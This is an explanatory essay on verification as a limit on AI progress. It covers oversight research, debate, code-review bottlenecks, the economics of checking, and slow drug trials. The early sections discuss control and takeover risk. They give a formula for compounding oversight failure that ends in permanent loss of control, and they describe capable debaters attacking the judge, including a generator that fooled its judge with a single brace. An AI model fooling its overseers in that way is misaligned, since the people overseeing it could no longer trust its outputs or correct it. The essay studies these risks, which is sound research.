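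If the agents' method worked in general, a weak judge would hardly be a handicap. But it didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, possibly because the agents could try many methods and keep whatever scored well, which favours methods that happen to suit particular models and data. Calculating the score also requires correct labels. Nobody has enough of those for a hard-to-check task, so a developer would have to choose a method using checkable tasks and trust it to work on hard-to-check ones.

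Still, the study is evidence against the claim that verifiers must improve more slowly than generators. Once someone found a way to score progress on oversight, the agents could work on it like any other checkable problem.

### Judging for capability and judging for safety

A judge that is good enough to make a model more capable may still be too unreliable to make it safe. Training can succeed despite many scattered mistakes by the judge, and developers can usually discard a model that has gone wrong. Safety depends more on the worst cases, and some failures can't be undone.

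Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, claude.ai, if it had read every change to the company's code. Such a reviewer is valuable to a software company because the programmers had missed all of those bugs. But a safeguard that let through two-thirds of dangerous actions would be unacceptable.

Engels and colleagues give a formula for how small risks add up. If oversight fails with probability p each time, and a single failure means permanent loss of control, the number of rounds after which the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

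$$\frac{\log(1/2)}{\log(1-p)}$$

If each round has an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure reaches about 50% after 69 rounds. If the chance per round is 1 in 10,000, this takes about 6,900 rounds. The paper compares the 1 in 10,000 failure rate with the American safety goal for nuclear reactors, a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. None of the paper's four games came anywhere near this standard.

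Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, treats the two purposes very differently. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*, a summary of an interview with him, that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves.

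Others disagree about how hard that problem is. In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, debated Geoffrey Irving, first author of the debate paper and now chief scientist at Resolution, at the ILIAD III conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that they began by naming beliefs they expected each other to reject, and showed how much they disagreed by the height of their hands. Yudkowsky said that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not achieve *superalignment*, which means getting AI far more capable than people to do what people want. Irving indicated strong disagreement.

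Yudkowsky's position follows from his broader view of superintelligence. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement he co-wrote, argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected result of building one with anything like today's methods is human extinction. If that is right, an overseer would have to judge a far more capable opponent that is looking for the overseer's weaknesses, which is much harder than grading honest mistakes.

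A commenter in the online discussion *shah and yudkowsky on alignment plans* raises a similar worry about debate, that capable debaters would attack the judging process itself, and thinks this is close to Yudkowsky's own objection. The objection is serious because debate can reduce a million-entry ledger to one entry but still relies on the judge to read that entry correctly. A generator may find a way to fool the judge, as one did with a single brace in Huang and colleagues' experiment. A supporter of debate can reply that one small question is much easier to protect than a whole report, since people can spend hours on it or check it with a program. That works for a ledger entry, but less well when the last point in dispute is whether a policy is fair.

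Irving thinks that oversight experiments since the original work on obfuscated arguments have been too underpowered to detect the problem, so a good result in one of them doesn't show that the problem is absent. He wants more experiments with human participants and datasets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments.

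## Human review and slow experiments as limits on the pace of progress

Even a reviewer who is always right needs time to check each piece of work, so AI output can pile up awaiting human review no matter how capable the AI is.

*Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer design, gives the overall gain from speeding up only part of a process. If a share s of the original time goes to a part that stays the same, and everything else becomes k times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

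$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 of which are spent on review. If everything except review becomes ten times faster, the other 80 days shrink to 8 and the project takes 28 days, making it about 3.6 times faster. Even if the other work took no time, review would still take 20 days, so the project could be at most five times faster.

| Other work | Review | Length of project | Overall speed-up |
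|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | Unchanged | 28 days | 3.6 |
| 100 times faster | Unchanged | 20.8 days | 4.8 |
| 10 times faster | Twice as fast | 18 days | 5.6 |
| 10 times faster | Takes 50% longer | 38 days | 2.6 |

In the first row, review rises from 20% of the project to 71%. From there, doubling the speed of review helps more than making everything else another ten times faster. The last row shows the result if AI also slows review, for example because there is more code to read.

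The law describes how long one project takes. A company with many projects can work on one while another waits, so hiring reviewers can increase the number it finishes each year even if none finishes sooner.

### Code review

Anthropic says it has run into Amdahl's law in its own work, with human review of code becoming a new bottleneck. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines of code exaggerates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI had roughly quadrupled their output, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

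An automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed code change at Anthropic before it can merge. By one estimate, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. That estimate doesn't account for false alarms, which take time to rule out. Catching more bugs also doesn't shorten the review queue if a person still has to read every change.

Other companies have similar queues. Houck (2026) reports in *What are code reviews even for?* that over one year at Meta, the typical code change doubled in length and each developer made 51% more changes. That is roughly three times as much code to review per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

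The best evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which estimates the effects of AI coding tools from differences in when firms adopted them. With AI agents, developers wrote more code, but much of the gain didn't reach finished software because review took longer. In a later version of the study, which covers 655 firms and is summarised in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026), proposed changes rose by 35.7%, but completed tasks rose by only 13.7%, and the time from proposal to approval grew by 56.1%.

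Firms responded by moving people from coding to reviewing. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. The number of bug reports didn't change significantly, which suggests that reviewers were catching the extra mistakes. Woodruff notes, however, that bug reports are a poor measure of serious outages, and that firms that pay for data on their engineering are probably more disciplined than most. Hiring more reviewers may not help quickly, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews.

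Chen and Stratton also found that a larger share of changes needed revision. The queue therefore grew partly because the work was worse, and a better generator could shorten it even if reviewers got no faster.

According to Woodruff, the study ends with a simulation in which software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review stays at its current pace. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Even in the first case, the models could keep improving while the firms' output levels off.

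Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that even more of the gain from AI was lost between writing code and releasing it. They matched developers on GitHub who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Together, three generations of tools increased saved code changes by 180%, but increased the number of projects that developers worked on by only 50% and releases by only 30%.

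Review probably explains only part of this drop, because a release also depends on planning and on whether anyone wants the software. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps during their first three months didn't rise on any of the four. Sometimes the slow step comes after checking. Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and that fixing them is now the bottleneck in cyber defence.

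### The economics of checking

Catalini and colleagues extend the argument from software to the whole economy. Their model gives each task a cost to automate and a cost to verify:

$$c_A = \frac{H}{K(A+P)} \qquad\qquad c_H = \frac{w\,t}{S}$$

H is the complexity of the task, K is computing power, and A and P are public and private knowledge. On the right, w is the expert's wage, t is the time until the true result becomes known, and S is the expert's experience. Doubling computing power halves the cost of automation but does not change the cost of verification. A task whose result takes a year to appear costs 365 times as much to verify as one whose result appears in a day, even if the expert does no more work. This is because someone is responsible for any hidden error until the result appears.

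More experienced experts check work faster but cost more. If an expert with twice the experience checks twice as fast but earns three times as much, verification costs 50% more. Work counts as verifiable only if checking it costs less than a set budget.

Besides assuming that AI can't make checking cheaper, the model treats a check as ordinary production once it is automated, as with a unit test. Only checks that still need a person count as verification. This definition makes it almost certain that people will be the bottleneck in verification, but it leaves open how much work will need them.

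The model's production function is surprisingly optimistic. It combines human judgement with measurable work, including the verified work of AI agents, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. Catalini and colleagues chose this form for simplicity, and it allows a large enough increase in one input to make up for any shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues instead estimated how well AI output can substitute for human effort, and found that it does so poorly. Their *elasticity of substitution* was 0.25, compared with 1 for Cobb-Douglas. Amdahl's law corresponds to 0.5. If both inputs start with equal weight and human effort stays fixed, total output grows as follows:

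| Elasticity of substitution | AI output grows 10-fold | AI output grows 100-fold | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Catalini and colleagues) | 3.2 times | 10 times | None |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0.25 (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.26 times | 1.26 times | 1.26 times |

Human checking caps output in Catalini and colleagues' production function only if the share of AI work that people can verify falls about as fast as the amount of work grows. That could happen if each reviewer can read only a limited amount. The estimate of 0.25 supports a cap better, but it comes from software developers using the tools of 2022 to 2026, and it would change if AI took over more of the later stages.

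Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of expert checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, and AI is taking over the routine tasks that juniors used to learn from. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, an article for the business school MIT Sloan, Murray cites the paper's figure that employment among younger workers in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen by about 16%. If this continues, the worst shortage of reviewers would come years from now, when today's senior staff retire.

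### Experiments that take years

More reviewers can't speed up a check that depends on a disease running its course. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had given the first patient a dose of rentosertib in a Phase 3 trial, the last stage of testing before approval. The company used AI to discover and design the drug, which is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs.

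Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports the company's planned dates. Counted from the first dose, they give this schedule:

| Stage | Planned end | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol 320 patients | November 2028 | 26 |
| Treat the last patient for 52 weeks | November 2029 | 12 |
| Produce initial results | December 2029 | 1 |
| Apply for approval | March 2030 | 3 |
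| Wait for the regulator's decision | September 2030 | 6 |

Insilico's chief executive says AI has let the company go from nothing to a drug candidate in as little as 9 to 18 months, but that after this "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Insilico picked one drug's target in 2019, so if the drug is approved in 2030, the process will have taken almost 11 years. Cutting 18 months of design work from that schedule would shorten it by only about 14%.

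More than half of the 48 months goes to finding patients. The plan requires each of about 50 hospitals and clinics to enrol one patient roughly every four months. If Insilico could enrol patients twice as fast, the whole process would take 35 months. But the 52 weeks of treatment would remain even if every other stage took no time.

Developers also learn very little from a trial like this about how to improve the AI that designed the drug, since it yields one main result after several years. Slow checks could therefore limit the AI's ability as well as the speed of progress. But a model can still learn from quicker, less reliable measures, such as whether a molecule binds to its target, so the slow trial doesn't by itself cap the model's ability.

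### Research by AI agents

Research that happens entirely on a computer should be much easier to check, because anyone with the code and data can run it again. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined what the developers of 24 automated research systems had published. Most do AI research, and some write complete papers. The developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds (numbers that let others repeat the same random choices) or the records needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% had any reported method for checking that a result was new.

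Nine of the systems could use their results to decide what to do next without a person. In seven, this only meant rerunning experiments mechanically. For the eighth, the developers claimed it did more than that, but nobody outside the team had checked. The ninth, the only one with external validation, was built before language-model agents existed.

The sample is small, and the survey's two coders agreed less often about novelty checks and autonomy than about which files were public. The survey also measures what developers disclose more than how hard their results are to verify. Publishing a random seed takes very little effort, so some of this verification gap could close quickly if journals or funders required better records, though such requirements would not shorten the time a patient's lungs take to respond.

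### What could shorten the wait

People can check a random sample of AI work instead of all of it. If a reviewer finds no faults in 300 randomly chosen items, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the items are faulty. This holds whether there are 10,000 items or 10 million, so human checking doesn't have to grow with output. But 1% of 10 million is 100,000 faulty items, and the sample doesn't reveal which ones they are. Random sampling therefore suits work where each mistake is small and easy to fix. It offers little protection against a single security hole, and it can't speed up the testing of an individual drug.

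Choosing what to check by risk is more promising for software. *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (Laycock, 2026) suggests that companies have been using code review to solve the wrong problems. In a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026), developers rated directing reviewers' attention to the most important concerns among the most useful strategies, along with giving review more resources and making code authors do more of the checking themselves.

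Automated reviewers can help with this sorting. Osmani (2026) writes in *Agentic Code Review* that he has coding agents triage the changes other people propose to his open-source projects, and that this has greatly changed how he spends his time. The evidence from companies that these tools help is weaker. Most of the firms in Chen and Stratton's study had AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. Murphy-Hill found that people who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up, though this may be because people with the longest review queues were the most eager to try it.

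An automated reviewer removes the human delay only if a firm lets it approve work. Many firms may be doing this without good evidence that it is safe. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers, paid for by a company that sells AI review. 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written. Lu and colleagues found that models gain least from this kind of checking. Only 14% of respondents said their organisations had clear and consistent standards for reviewing AI-written code. Formal proofs are a safer way to replace human review, but only for the properties that someone has specified.

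Better simulation could reduce the number of failed drug trials. Suppose one candidate in ten succeeds and simulation raises this to one in five. A company would then need half as many trials per approved drug, though each trial would take as long as before. Simulations also need to be checked against real results, so they are least reliable for new kinds of treatment, which have few results to check against.

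Laboratory experiments can get much faster. Ding and colleagues describe a robot that searched for better catalysts on its own, and a laboratory called A-Lab that made dozens of inorganic compounds automatically. Critics later questioned whether A-Lab had correctly identified what it had made. Automating synthesis had left identification as the weak step, much as automating coding has left review as the weak step in software.

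A drug trial can save time by measuring something that changes early. Patients with pulmonary fibrosis typically live two to four years after diagnosis, so a trial that measures their lung capacity can finish sooner than one that measures survival. But a drug could improve lung capacity without extending patients' lives. Some effects also take longer to appear than any trial lasts. Anthropic concedes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. An early warning sign might predict a side effect that takes ten years to develop, but researchers need records of patients followed for ten years to know that the sign is reliable.
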